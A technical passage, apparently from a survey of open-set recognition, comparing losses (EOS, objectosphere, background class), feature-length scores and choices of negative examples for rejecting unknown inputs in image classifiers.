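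Outlier exposure also works for models without classes if a different second loss term replaces the equal targets. Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is. After training on CIFAR-10, the network assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, and its AUROC for telling them apart was 0.158. Adding a term that penalised high probabilities for negative examples raised the AUROC to 0.758.

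### How the scores relate to those of a background class

Equal targets and a background class look like opposite designs, but with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the scores of one follow from those of the other. Consider all the training examples that look like some input *x*. Let $p_c$ be the share that belongs to known class *c* and $p_{\text{neg}}$ the share that is negative. The best scores for a network with a background class, written *B*, are these shares themselves:

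$$B_c = p_c, \qquad B_{K+1} = p_{\text{neg}}$$

The average EOS loss on the same examples is

$$-\sum_c p_c \log S_c - p_{\text{neg}} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log S_c = -\sum_c \left(p_c + \frac{p_{\text{neg}}}{K}\right)\log S_c$$

This is a cross-entropy whose targets are the numbers in brackets, and those add up to 1. It is lowest when the scores equal the targets, so

$$S_c = B_c + \frac{B_{K+1}}{K}$$

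The EOS network in effect divides the background score equally among the known classes. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proved the same formula for the loss used in outlier exposure. Adding the same amount to every known score does not change which is largest, so the two ideal networks also agree on the known label for each input.

The conversion works in only one direction. The table applies it to four inputs. The first two are the smudged digit and the letter resembling a 4 from the discussion of background scores.

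| Input | Background-class network: "4" | "9" | Background | EOS network: "4" | "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged digit | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.455 |
| Letter resembling a 4 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.595 | 0.045 |
| Letter unlike any digit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Digit too faint to read | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The last two inputs have identical EOS scores, while their background scores are 1 and 0. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country. If poker chips are the negative examples, an ideal EOS network gives equal scores to a chip and to the common side of a coin, so no threshold can separate them. A network with a background class separates them easily.

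This is a serious failure when the task is to decide whether an object is a coin, but it matters little when the task is to name the coin's country, because a system that accepted the common side would have to guess the country anyway.

When the rejection rule uses the largest known score, the two ideal networks behave almost identically. The EOS score is higher by at most 1/*K*, and the increase is largest for inputs that look negative. With ten classes, this can change which of two inputs scores higher. For example, an input with a known score of 0.46 and a background score of 0.5 rises to 0.51, above an input with a known score of 0.50 and a background score of zero. With 116 dog classes, the increase is at most 0.009.

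### Where trained networks differ

The formula holds only if both networks give negative examples the same weight, which is not the case in every published comparison. Palechor and colleagues reduced the weight of their large background class but left all weights at 1 for the EOS loss. In the earlier example of a handwritten "l" that looks exactly like a "1", the ideal score for "1" is 0.963 with a background class and their class weights, but 0.55 with the EOS loss and equal weights. A difference in results between two such networks may therefore come from the weights rather than the choice of targets.

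Bitterwolf and colleagues removed this confusion by training all their networks on the same schedule, using negative examples from the OpenImages photograph collection. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it after other researchers found offensive pictures in it. The table gives false positive rates at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. The last two columns are for the same network with different rejection scores.

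| Known classes | Inputs to reject | Normal training | Outlier exposure | Background class, largest known score | Background class, background score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of seven datasets | 53.0% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six datasets | 67.6% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 31.1% |
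| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5% | 47.4% | 37.1% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 93.9% |

When inputs were scored by their largest known-class score, the background class came within two percentage points of outlier exposure on both averages, much as the formula predicts. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that a reject class performed worse than equal targets, but the controlled comparison gives little evidence that equal targets are better in general.

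The choice of score mattered more than the choice of loss. The background score was best on house numbers and worst on the other CIFAR dataset, where it accepted more images than a normally trained network. This score measures only whether an input looks more like the known images or more like OpenImages, and the two CIFAR datasets contain the same kind of small photographs. The largest known score also reflects how clearly the input belongs to one class, so it depends less on which negative examples the engineer chose.

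Bitterwolf and colleagues also built the ideal score by combining an ordinary classifier with an output that estimated whether an input was known or negative. When the two shared one network up to the last layer, the average false positive rate was 16.1% on CIFAR-10, close to that of outlier exposure, and 33.1% on CIFAR-100. With two separate networks, the rates were 21.4% and 41.9%. Negative examples thus seem to help partly by changing the features that the classifier uses, which an analysis of ideal scores leaves out.

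The two designs can also behave differently where there are no training examples. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained small ReLU networks on two clusters of points in a plane, with negative points placed close around them, and tested the networks across a much larger square. With equal targets, the network assigned many distant points to one of the known classes with high confidence. With a reject class, it rejected the distant points.

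This fits how ReLU networks behave far from their training data, where the logit with the steepest slope becomes the largest. Equal scores there would require all the slopes to match, whereas a reject class only needs its logit to have the steepest slope. Training does not guarantee either condition. When Vernekar and colleagues spread the negative points over the whole square, both designs worked.

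Lee and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for equal targets in a similar experiment, where 100 negative points from the middle of the square were enough to keep confidence low everywhere outside the known clusters. Their points filled an area around the clusters instead of lying along the edges, which may explain the difference. Both experiments use two-dimensional inputs, where a hundred points can cover much of the space, so they are weak evidence about photographs.

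A network with a background class has to give its extra output a score near 1 on every negative example. This requires a large gap between logits, and therefore a sufficiently long deep feature vector, whereas equal scores are possible with a very short one. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that when negative examples closely resemble a known class, training with equal targets also shortens the feature vectors of that known class. Training a background class on the same images did not have this effect.

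## The objectosphere loss and the length of deep features

The EOS loss evens out the scores of negative examples but controls the length of their feature vectors only indirectly. In the digit network of Dhamija and colleagues, unknown characters already had shorter feature vectors than digits after ordinary training, and the EOS loss shortened the unknown characters' vectors further. Some overlap in length remained, because the EOS loss does not require a digit's vector to be long, and a letter's vector can be long if it is perpendicular to the class weights. The objectosphere loss adds a target length for both groups.

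### The added penalty

The loss on a training example is

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x)\rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is known} \\ \lVert F(x)\rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is negative} \end{cases}$$

where $J_E$ is the EOS loss, ξ is the minimum length for known examples and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The objectosphere is the region outside a sphere of radius ξ around the origin, where the features of known examples should lie.

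The table shows the penalty for ξ = 50 and λ = 0.01, two values chosen for illustration. The pull is the rate at which the penalty changes with length.

| Feature length | Penalty if known | Outward pull | Penalty if negative | Inward pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 6.25 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.0 |

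The penalty acts only on the length of the feature vector, so the vector's direction, and therefore the label, still depends on the EOS part of the loss. The penalty also shortens a letter's vector when that vector is perpendicular to all the class weights, which the EOS loss does not do.

Once the softmax score of a correctly classified digit is close to 1, cross-entropy has almost no effect, but the penalty keeps lengthening the digit's vector until its length reaches ξ. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that training with equal targets also shortened the features of known classes that resemble negative ones, and the penalty should counteract this. However, it also lengthens the vectors of misclassified digits, even though shortening them can reduce the cross-entropy loss.

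### Choosing ξ and λ

A larger ξ does not automatically separate the two groups better. If all deep features double in length and the last layer's weights halve, the logits and softmax scores stay the same. If ξ also doubles and λ falls to a quarter, the penalty stays the same too, so the two settings are equivalent. For an idealised network, only the product λξ² matters. It equals the penalty on a known example whose feature is zero, which is 25 in the table.

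In practice the two settings can still give different results, because engineers usually penalise large weights and because longer features change the size of the training steps. Dhamija and colleagues warn that ξ can affect the learning rate. They also note that a larger ξ generally lengthens the features of both known and unknown inputs, and that only the separation between them matters.

They suggest choosing both parameters by holding out some of the negative classes. With letters as negatives, an engineer could train on A to M, check how well the network rejects N to Z, then repeat this with other values of ξ and λ. Trying three values of each takes nine training runs, plus a final one on all the letters. Since the product of ξ and λ matters most, fixing ξ and varying only λ may be enough. Either way, the held-out letters are all Latin, so the best setting for them may not be best for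 another script.

### Why zero is the only minimum for a negative example

For a last layer without bias terms, Dhamija and colleagues proved that the loss on a negative example is at its minimum only when the deep feature is the zero vector. The two parts of the loss have separate lower limits:

$$J_E(x) \geq \log K, \qquad \lambda \lVert F(x)\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

Their sum is therefore at least log *K*, and it equals log *K* only if both parts are at their minimums. The penalty is at its minimum only when F(x) is zero, which also minimizes the EOS part. Every other feature vector has a higher loss, including the long perpendicular ones that minimize the EOS loss alone.

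For an unknown input, the loss has no local minimum other than the one where the feature vector is zero. The EOS loss is convex in the logits, the logits are linear in the feature vector, and the squared length is strictly convex, so moving the vector straight towards zero lowers the loss from any starting point.

This proof treats the feature vector as if it could be chosen freely for each input, but a network computes the features of all inputs with the same weights. If a letter O looks exactly like a digit 0, the network has to give both the same vector, even though the letter's should have length zero and the digit's at least ξ. The proof therefore locates the minimum for a single example but doesn't show that training will reach it.

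The condition on biases also matters because, with biases of 1, 0 and 0 for three classes, a zero feature gives scores of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the EOS part of the loss moves the minimum away from zero. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the biases out. Layer normalisation directly before the last layer is also an obstacle because it gives all feature vectors the same length, apart from the effect of learned multipliers and offsets.

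Most importantly, the proof does not cover unknown classes. The loss has no term for Devanagari characters, so the feature vector of a Devanagari character will be short only if what the network learned from digits and letters happens to make it short. A character that strongly activates the features of a 3 can still have a long vector pointing towards the class 3.

### Multiplying the score by the length

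Because the loss trains known and negative examples to have different lengths, Dhamija and colleagues propose using the length in the rejection rule as well. Their scaled score is

$$S_c(x) \cdot \lVert F(x)\rVert$$

The length multiplies the scores of all classes equally, so the predicted label stays the same. It can change only the order in which inputs pass the threshold.

An ideal case shows what the length adds. Consider all the training examples that look like a given input, and let *p* be the share of them that are known. If their feature vectors have length *r*, with *r* no greater than ξ, the average penalty is

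$$\lambda\left[p\,(\xi - r)^2 + (1-p)\,r^2\right]$$

The expected length penalty is lowest when the feature length *r* equals *p*ξ, where *p* is the probability that the input is known. If we ignore the EOS term's effect on length, *r*/ξ therefore estimates this probability, which ordinary softmax leaves out. For inputs that are certainly known, the penalty is the same at any length of at least ξ.

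The next table applies this to the four inputs used earlier to compare the EOS loss with a background class, again with ξ = 50.

| Input | Probability of being known | Largest EOS score | Ideal length | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged digit | 0.95 | 0.505 | 47.5 | 24.0 |
| Letter resembling a 4 | 0.55 | 0.595 | 27.5 | 16.4 |
| Letter unlike any digit | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit too faint to read | 1.00 | 0.100 | at least 50 | at least 5.0 |

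The softmax score alone ranks the letter resembling a 4 above the smudged digit, and scaling the score reverses that order. The faint digit and the letter unlike any digit have identical EOS scores, and scaling separates them too.

LeNet++ cannot produce the case in the last row. Its feature vectors have two dimensions, so a long vector always lies close to some digit's direction and gives that digit a high score. Length and softmax score therefore give much the same information. This may be why scaling did not help LeNet++ in Dhamija and colleagues' experiments, although it did help the much wider ResNet-18.

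### Measured entropies and lengths

Dhamija and colleagues measured the entropy of the softmax scores and the length of the deep features for LeNet++ networks trained with each loss. The table gives averages over the test inputs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training loss | Entropy, digits | Entropy, unknown inputs | Length, digits | Length, unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.015 (0.084) | 0.318 (0.312) | 94.9 (27.5) | 32.3 (18.5) |
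| EOS | 0.050 (0.159) | 1.984 (0.394) | 50.1 (17.4) | 1.5 (2.5) |
| Objectosphere | 0.056 (0.168) | 2.031 (0.432) | 76.8 (28.6) | 2.2 (4.7) |

Both new losses also worked on unknown classes, raising their average entropy close to the maximum of 2.30. Most of the increase came from the EOS loss. The length penalty added only 0.05, which is small compared with the variation between inputs.

The case for the penalty depends more on feature length. Dhamija and colleagues credit the objectosphere loss with the greatest separation, and it does produce the largest gap between the two average lengths, 74.6 against 48.6 for the EOS loss. But the scale of the features is arbitrary, so the gap should be compared with the spread within each group. Divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, the gap is 2.7 for softmax, 3.9 for the EOS loss and 3.6 for the objectosphere loss. On this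 measure, the penalty did not improve the separation. Dhamija and colleagues also found that, with some random starting weights, LeNet++ did as well or better with the EOS loss, which they attribute to the network's two-dimensional features.

The averages also don't show the unknown inputs most likely to be falsely accepted. With the objectosphere loss, the standard deviation of the feature lengths for unknown inputs is more than twice their average. Since a length can't be negative, a minority of these inputs must have much longer vectors than the rest. Rejecting them requires a stricter threshold, which may also reject digits.

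### Inputs far from the training data

The theorem of Hein and colleagues about distant inputs holds whatever the loss, so it still applies to a ReLU network trained with the objectosphere loss. Far enough along a ray, the deep feature is an affine function of the input, just as the logits are:

$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha u + v$$

where *u* and *v* are fixed vectors. Unless *u* is zero, the feature length grows in proportion to α. If *u* is zero, the logits stop changing along the ray. Otherwise, under the theorem's condition, the top softmax score approaches 1 while the length keeps growing, so the scaled score has no upper limit.

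The small one-dimensional network from the discussion of that theorem illustrates the problem. Its training examples were near 1 and 3, and its three hidden units serve as the deep feature.

| Input | Feature length | Top softmax score | Scaled score | Top logit divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 52.3 | 1.000 | 52.3 | 0.42 |

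The distant input at 40 scores only slightly higher than the training examples with plain softmax, but about 60 times as high with the scaled score. Negative examples near 10 could teach the network to produce short features there, but they would not determine what happens at 40 or 4,000.

Without biases, dividing a logit by the feature length gives the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between the weight and feature vectors. The result stays bounded however far out the input lies. PostMax, a post-processing method by Cruz and colleagues, divides the largest logit by the feature length. They chose division because they had found that unknown inputs have longer features than known ones, the reverse of what Dhamija and colleagues saw in 2018.

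### Evidence for short features

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?*, tracked feature lengths during training. They trained a small convolutional network on six CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as unknowns. All images had features of similar length at the start, but the features of the known classes grew much longer than those of the unknown classes. This happened with both 2-dimensional and 128-dimensional features.

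Vaze and colleagues explain this with the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the feature vector of a correctly classified example gets longer. If an example is hard and a wrong class has a high logit, shortening the vector can lower the loss instead. They expect the network to give images from unknown classes short vectors, as it does hard examples. In their experiment, feature length alone worked very well as a rejection score. But the explanation depends on unknown inputs producing uncertain predictions, and Li and colleagues found that many do not in networks trained on ImageNet.

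The growth of known features cannot fully explain the difference in length. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) trained a network with a penalty on large weights, which shortened features overall as training went on. Known inputs still ended up with longer features than unknown ones.

In their own explanation, Park and colleagues treat feature length as the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the network. For a given input, the layers after a hidden layer act like a single matrix that turns that layer's features into logits. Park and colleagues replace every positive entry of this matrix with +1 and every other entry with −1, which gives a cruder classifier that only adds and subtracts features.

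Suppose four features have the values 3, 0, 2 and 0. A class with the signs +, −, +, − has a logit of 3 + 2 = 5, which is the sum of the feature values. A class with the signs −, +, +, − has a logit of −3 + 2 = −1. When the active features exactly match the plus signs of one class, the largest logit of the hidden classifier equals the sum of the feature values. Park and colleagues use this sum instead of Euclidean length to measure the length of the feature vector.

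An unknown input therefore has a short feature vector if the hidden classifier has low confidence on it. The theorem does not guarantee low confidence, however. If an unknown input strongly activates the features of a known class, the hidden classifier can be as overconfident as the visible one.

Park and colleagues also trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 images with different sets of labels. Even with random labels, feature length separated unknown inputs from the training images. It also separated unknown inputs from new images of the known classes, but only when the training images that shared a label were related. When every image had the same label, the network did not learn to separate unknown inputs by feature length. The difference in length thus seems to come from learning to tell images apart, whatever the classes are.

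### Evidence against it in larger networks

The same measure of length barely separated known from unknown images when ImageNet was the known data. Park and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.924 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and 0.580 with ImageNet. On ImageNet, a threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 95% of unknown ones. The two networks differed in design, training and number of classes, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the drop.

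Dividing the length by the number of active features raised the AUROC on ImageNet to 0.923. This works because known images activate fewer features than unknown ones. The familiarity hypothesis paper, however, found that known images activate more features above a fixed level. The two results are compatible if known images activate a few features strongly and unknown images activate many features weakly.

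Many weak activations can produce a long feature vector. Four features with a value of 5 give a Euclidean length of 10, while 200 features with a value of 1 give a length of 14.1. Cruz and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their finding that large networks trained on ImageNet generally give unknown inputs longer features. They argue that random features seldom combine into a strong response when there are few classes, but that many small activations can add up to a strong response when there are a thousand.

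To illustrate this, they took 20 images of one ImageNet class and, from each of five unknown datasets, 20 images that a large vision transformer had assigned to that class. The average feature length was 3.48 for the known images and between 5.26 and 5.92 for the unknown groups. The largest logit divided by feature length averaged 2.64 for the known images and at most 1.84 for any unknown group. Multiplying these averages suggests that the raw logits were about 9 in both cases, so the maximum logit score would hardly have separated known from unknown images.

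The example covers one class in one network, and all the unknown images in it had already fooled the classifier. Selecting such images favours inputs with large logits, and hence probably long features. But Cruz and colleagues report the pattern more generally, and two of them, Günther and Boult, also worked on the objectosphere paper. The group advises engineers to check a new network first and to multiply by the length instead of dividing if its unknown inputs have shorter features. This check requires a sample of unknown inputs, and its result may depend on which ones the engineer picks.

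### Lengths that vary by class and network

Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent difference in length between the features of known and unknown inputs. In Vaze and colleagues' plot of their two-dimensional features, some known classes had shorter vectors than the unknown images and others had longer ones, so a single threshold on length would reject whole known classes while accepting many unknown inputs. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a rejection rule should compare each input with the typical features of its predicted class.

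Whether known or unknown inputs have longer features also varies between networks trained in different ways. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied 44 publicly available ImageNet networks. In several that they examined closely, feature lengths varied strongly both between and within classes. They also report that unknown inputs can have longer features than known ones, and they attribute the opposite finding by Park and colleagues mostly to simple networks and very long training.

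Müller and Hein were trying to improve a rule that rejects inputs whose features lie far from every class average, relative to the spread of the training features. In the SwinV2-B network, short feature vectors had small distances whether or not the input was known, so the rule accepted many unknown images with short features. It often accepted images of a single colour for the same reason, even though they look easy to reject.

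When Müller and Hein rescaled all feature vectors to length 1, SwinV2-B's false positive rate on a cleaned set of unknown images fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. Rescaling improved the distance-based rule in 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation, whose feature lengths already varied little. These results show that differences in length can make a distance-based rule less accurate, but length may still contain useful information.

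The choice of layer may matter too. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unknown inputs often have shorter features, but that unfamiliar images can also activate a network's filters. The method measures the size of the activations in each block of layers, both for known images and for artificial unknowns made from them. It then uses the block where the ratio of the known images' activation size to that of the artificial unknowns is largest, which need not be the block that feeds the last layer.

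Most of this evidence comes from networks trained without negative examples, so it weakens the original motivation for the objectosphere loss more than the loss itself. The loss trains the network to shorten the features of negative examples, so it does not require unknown inputs to have short features beforehand, but the shortening must carry over to unknown classes. It did in LeNet++, where unknown features were already short. A network trained on many classes may start with long features for unknown inputs, built from many weak activations. Training would then have to suppress those activations using negative examples that may not produce them.

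## Which negative examples to train on

With the EOS loss, the objectosphere loss or a background class, the engineer has to choose the negative examples. That choice largely determines what the network learns to reject, because the network only has to learn some feature that separates the negatives from the known classes. If a crude feature is enough, the loss does not require a finer one.

Suppose the known classes are digits and the negatives are photographs. MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, so a network could tell them from photographs by checking for black corners. Once it gives all classes equal scores on every photograph, the gradient of the EOS loss on the photographs is zero, and adding more of them changes nothing. A handwritten letter also has black corners, so a network relying on this cue would treat it as a digit.

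### Letters and photographs

Dhamija and colleagues found this asymmetry with LeNet++. Training it on digits with letters as negatives also made it better at rejecting CIFAR photographs, but using CIFAR photographs as negatives did not make it robust to letters. They explain that letters share many attributes with digits, while the photographs look distinctly different. They compare the result to the known value of "hard negatives", examples that a network easily confuses with the classes it has to recognise.

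The successful direction was also the easier test, because photographs were fairly easy to reject even without training on negatives. At a threshold that let through one CIFAR photograph in 10,000, the network trained without negatives still classified 76.8% of digits correctly, and training on letters with the EOS loss raised this to 97.3%. For Devanagari characters, the network trained without negatives had no usable threshold at that rate.

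However, negatives close to the known classes do not protect against everything further away. In another experiment, Dhamija and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and half of the class groups in CIFAR-100 as negatives. At an FPR of 1%, the EOS loss raised the CCR from 0.234 to 0.350 when the unknowns came from the other half of CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 0.460 to 0.428 when the unknowns were house numbers.

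### Real classes close to the known ones

The simplest hard negatives are real classes that resemble the known ones. They should come from the same source as the known classes, because differences in image processing can accidentally create an easy cue. Bösch (2023), in *Suppressing the Extraction of Features from Unknown Samples*, notes that the handwritten letters in EMNIST were converted differently from the MNIST digits, which left the letters slightly blurrier. A network can use the blur to tell letters from digits without learning their shapes. Bösch therefore took the digits from EMNIST too, so that both groups had the same blur.

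Bösch then used eleven letters from the first part of the alphabet as negatives and eleven from the end as unknowns, leaving out letters that are hard to tell from digits. The EOS and objectosphere losses gave better OSCR curves than plain softmax on validation data, but the advantage largely disappeared on the test set, which contained the unknown letters. The losses made the scores on unknown letters more even across the digit classes. A confidence measure that is higher when the right digit gets a high score and when letters get equal scores for all digits rose from 0.60 to 0.80. But the ranking of inputs by score, on which the OSCR curve depends, hardly improved.

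*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) treats this as a general weakness of real negatives. No collection covers every input a system may receive, so a network trained to separate known inputs from one collection tends to overfit to that collection and generalises poorly to others. Several groups have therefore tried to generate negatives instead.

### Generated images

Most of these methods use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. But a GAN learns to imitate its training data, while a negative example has to differ from every known class.

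In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) used a generator that takes a class code as well as random numbers. During training, the code for "3" is 1 in the position for "3" and 0 elsewhere. To make negatives, they fed in mixed codes, such as 0.6 for "3" and 0.4 for "5". They kept an image only if an ordinary classifier did not assign it to the class with the largest share in its code, and trained a background class on the images they kept. This filter is loose, since it would keep a perfect "5" generated from a code that was mostly "3".

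On handwriting, with six digits known and four unknown, the method, G-OpenMax, identified unknown inputs more accurately than OpenMax, by nearly ten percentage points at the best threshold. A generator trained only on the digits 2 to 7 produced shapes resembling 8 and 9. On ImageNet photographs, Ge and colleagues saw no obvious improvement. Some generated mixtures were unrealistic blends, and others collapsed into a single class. The method relies on unknown classes being built from the same parts as known ones, which is plausible for pen strokes but much less so for a thousand kinds of object.

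Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, start from a real image instead. An encoder *E* compresses the image *x* to a short code, and a generator *G* turns codes back into images. They then search for a nearby code *z* whose image the classifier does not recognise, by minimising

$$\lVert z - E(x)\rVert^2 + \log\left(1 + \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{l_c(G(z))}\right)$$

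The first term keeps the new image similar to the original. The second term is small only when every logit is well below zero. With three classes, it is 4.08 for logits of 4, 1 and 0, and 0.05 when all three logits are −4. The resulting images become training examples for a background class.

Here the classifier's own logits determine what counts as unknown. The search ends at images that already get low logits, so it is not designed to find the images that cause false acceptances, which the classifier confidently mislabels.

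Adversarial reciprocal points learning (ARPL), a 2021 method by Chen, Peng and colleagues, trains its generator for both aims at once. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as known data but that the classifier cannot assign to any one class. The classifier is then trained to give these images even scores across the classes. These negatives have the same limitation as counterfactual images, because they also lie where the classifier is uncertain.

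### Generated and mixed features

OpenGAN generates deep features instead of images. The classifier stays fixed, and a small discriminator *D* learns to estimate whether a feature vector comes from a known input. It trains on known examples, real negatives and generated features, with separate weights for the last two:

$$\underset{\text{known } x}{\text{average}} \log D(x) + \lambda_o \underset{\text{negative } x}{\text{average}} \log(1 - D(x)) + \lambda_G \underset{\text{random } z}{\text{average}} \log(1 - D(G(z)))$$

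The discriminator maximises this sum while the generator minimises it. If the generator were perfect, its features would be identical to those of known inputs, and the discriminator could not tell them apart. Kong and Ramanan found that neither the final discriminator nor the one with the lowest training error worked, so they save discriminators throughout training and pick the one that best rejects a validation set of real outliers. Even the version that trains without real negatives therefore needs some to select a discriminator, though they report that the choice of outliers matters little for this step.

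PROSER, the method with placeholder outputs, needs no generator. Zhou and colleagues take two training images of different known classes, run both through the first part of the network and average their hidden features with a random weight. The rest of the network is trained to classify the mixture as the placeholder. Mixing happens within each training batch, so it adds almost no computation.

The method mixes hidden features rather than pixels because a mixture of pixels can resemble a third known class. For example, a 3 laid over a 6 can look like an 8, and training the network to reject it would make the network worse at recognising real 8s. Mixing hidden features also lets the network adjust the layers that produce the mixture. Accuracy on known classes fell only slightly, from 92.8% to 92.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.2% to 52.1% on Tiny ImageNet.

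The next table gives the AUROC for each method, with the softmax baseline from the same comparison in brackets. In each comparison, some of a dataset's classes are known and the rest are unknown.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-OpenMax | 0.896 (0.886) | 0.675 (0.677) | 0.580 (0.577) |
| Counterfactual images | 0.910 (0.886) | 0.699 (0.677) | 0.586 (0.577) |
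| PROSER | 0.943 (0.886) | 0.891 (0.677) | 0.693 (0.577) |
| OpenGAN, no real negatives in training | 0.988 (0.886) | 0.973 (0.757) | 0.907 (0.577) |

Training on generated images helped little on datasets of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the gain from counterfactual images was 0.022, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.038 between different choices of known classes.

PROSER's large gain on CIFAR-10 is less certain than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues copied the low baseline of 0.677 from earlier papers. The same baseline appears in the BackMix results. Their CIFAR-100 test is better evidence. In that test, adding either the mixed features or the placeholders alone improved on a plain network, and adding both worked best.

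OpenGAN's results are the strongest, but they depend on using features rather than pixels. With pixels, it reached only 0.881 on house numbers and 0.795 on Tiny ImageNet. OpenGAN also leaves the classifier unchanged, so like any post-processing method, it fails when known and unknown inputs have the same features.

### Negatives that are too close or mislabelled

Hard negatives are useful until they become indistinguishable from known examples. Bösch left "o", "i" and "l" out of the negatives for this reason, and "g" out of the unknown letters because it resembles a 9. With photographs, known classes usually end up among the negatives because nobody has checked the collection. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) cites a manual inspection in which 59.5% of sampled pictures from Places, a collection of scenes, belonged to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Researchers mostly use Places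 for unknown test images, but an engineer who took negatives from it would be training an ImageNet classifier to reject images from its own classes.

The formulas for ideal scores show the damage. Suppose a classifier for 100 classes trains on 1,000 pictures labelled "dog", while 500 similar pictures of dogs are among the negatives. With the EOS loss and equal weights, the ideal score for "dog" on such a picture is

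$$\frac{1000 + 500/100}{1500} = 0.67$$

Each of the other classes gets 0.003, so the network still predicts the right label, but a threshold of 0.7 would reject every dog. With 2,000 mislabelled dogs, the dog score drops to 0.34. A network trained with a background class instead would give that class 0.67 and "dog" 0.33, so picking the highest output would label every dog as background. In this ideal case, the EOS loss leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged but lowers the CCR at any useful threshold. A real network may also lose ordinary accuracy, because it has to fit contradictory targets with the same features.

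### How heavily to weight them

If each negative example counts *w* times as much as a known one, and a share *p* of the training examples that look like some input belongs to known class *c* while the rest are negative, the ideal EOS score is

$$S_c = \frac{p + w(1-p)/K}{p + w(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to ten digits with letters as negatives.

| Input | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
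| Stroke that is a "1" in 90% of cases, otherwise a letter | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Stroke that is a "1" in half of cases, otherwise a letter | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Smudged digit, equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Letter unlike any digit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The weight affects only inputs that could plausibly be either known or negative, where it changes which ones the system rejects first. As the threshold rises, a system trained with a low weight rejects smudged digits before letters that look like a 1, while one trained with a high weight rejects those letters first, along with the real 1s that resemble them. A high weight is therefore risky when the negatives contain mislabelled images. Engineers can tune the weight on held-out negative classes, as Dhamija and colleagues suggest for the settings of the objectosphere loss.

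### Words as negatives

Vision-language models such as CLIP need no pictures of negative classes. CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text, trained so that the vectors of matching images and text point in similar directions. It classifies a picture by picking the most similar class name from a list. An engineer can add names of negative classes to the list and reject any picture that matches one of them best. These names work like extra background outputs but require no training.

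Miller tested this with 50,000 ImageNet pictures and several models. Each model classified each picture twice, once with all 1,000 class names available and once with the correct name removed, so that naming any class was an error. The negative words were random strings such as "braxl". The table compares results without negative words and with 2,500 of them. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, at a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers.

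| Model | Accuracy with full list | Errors with correct name removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% → 57.3% | 50,000 → 35,092 | 46.2% → 49.8% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% → 68.4% | 50,000 → 22,872 | 52.8% → 66.1% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% → 69.1% | 50,000 → 21,230 | 54.7% → 68.2% |

The random words removed many errors, but models also matched them to thousands of pictures whose correct name was on the list. For CLIP, precision rose much less than the number of errors fell. Miller found that in some models the words mainly removed low-confidence errors, which a threshold would have rejected anyway.

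Later methods choose real words. NegLabel ranks the nouns and adjectives of WordNet, a large lexical database, by their similarity to the known class names and keeps the 15% that are least similar. Its score for an image is the known classes' share of a softmax over all the labels:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known } y} e^{100\, s(x,y)}}{\sum_{\text{known } y} e^{100\, s(x,y)} + \sum_{\text{negative } y} e^{100\, s(x,y)}}$$

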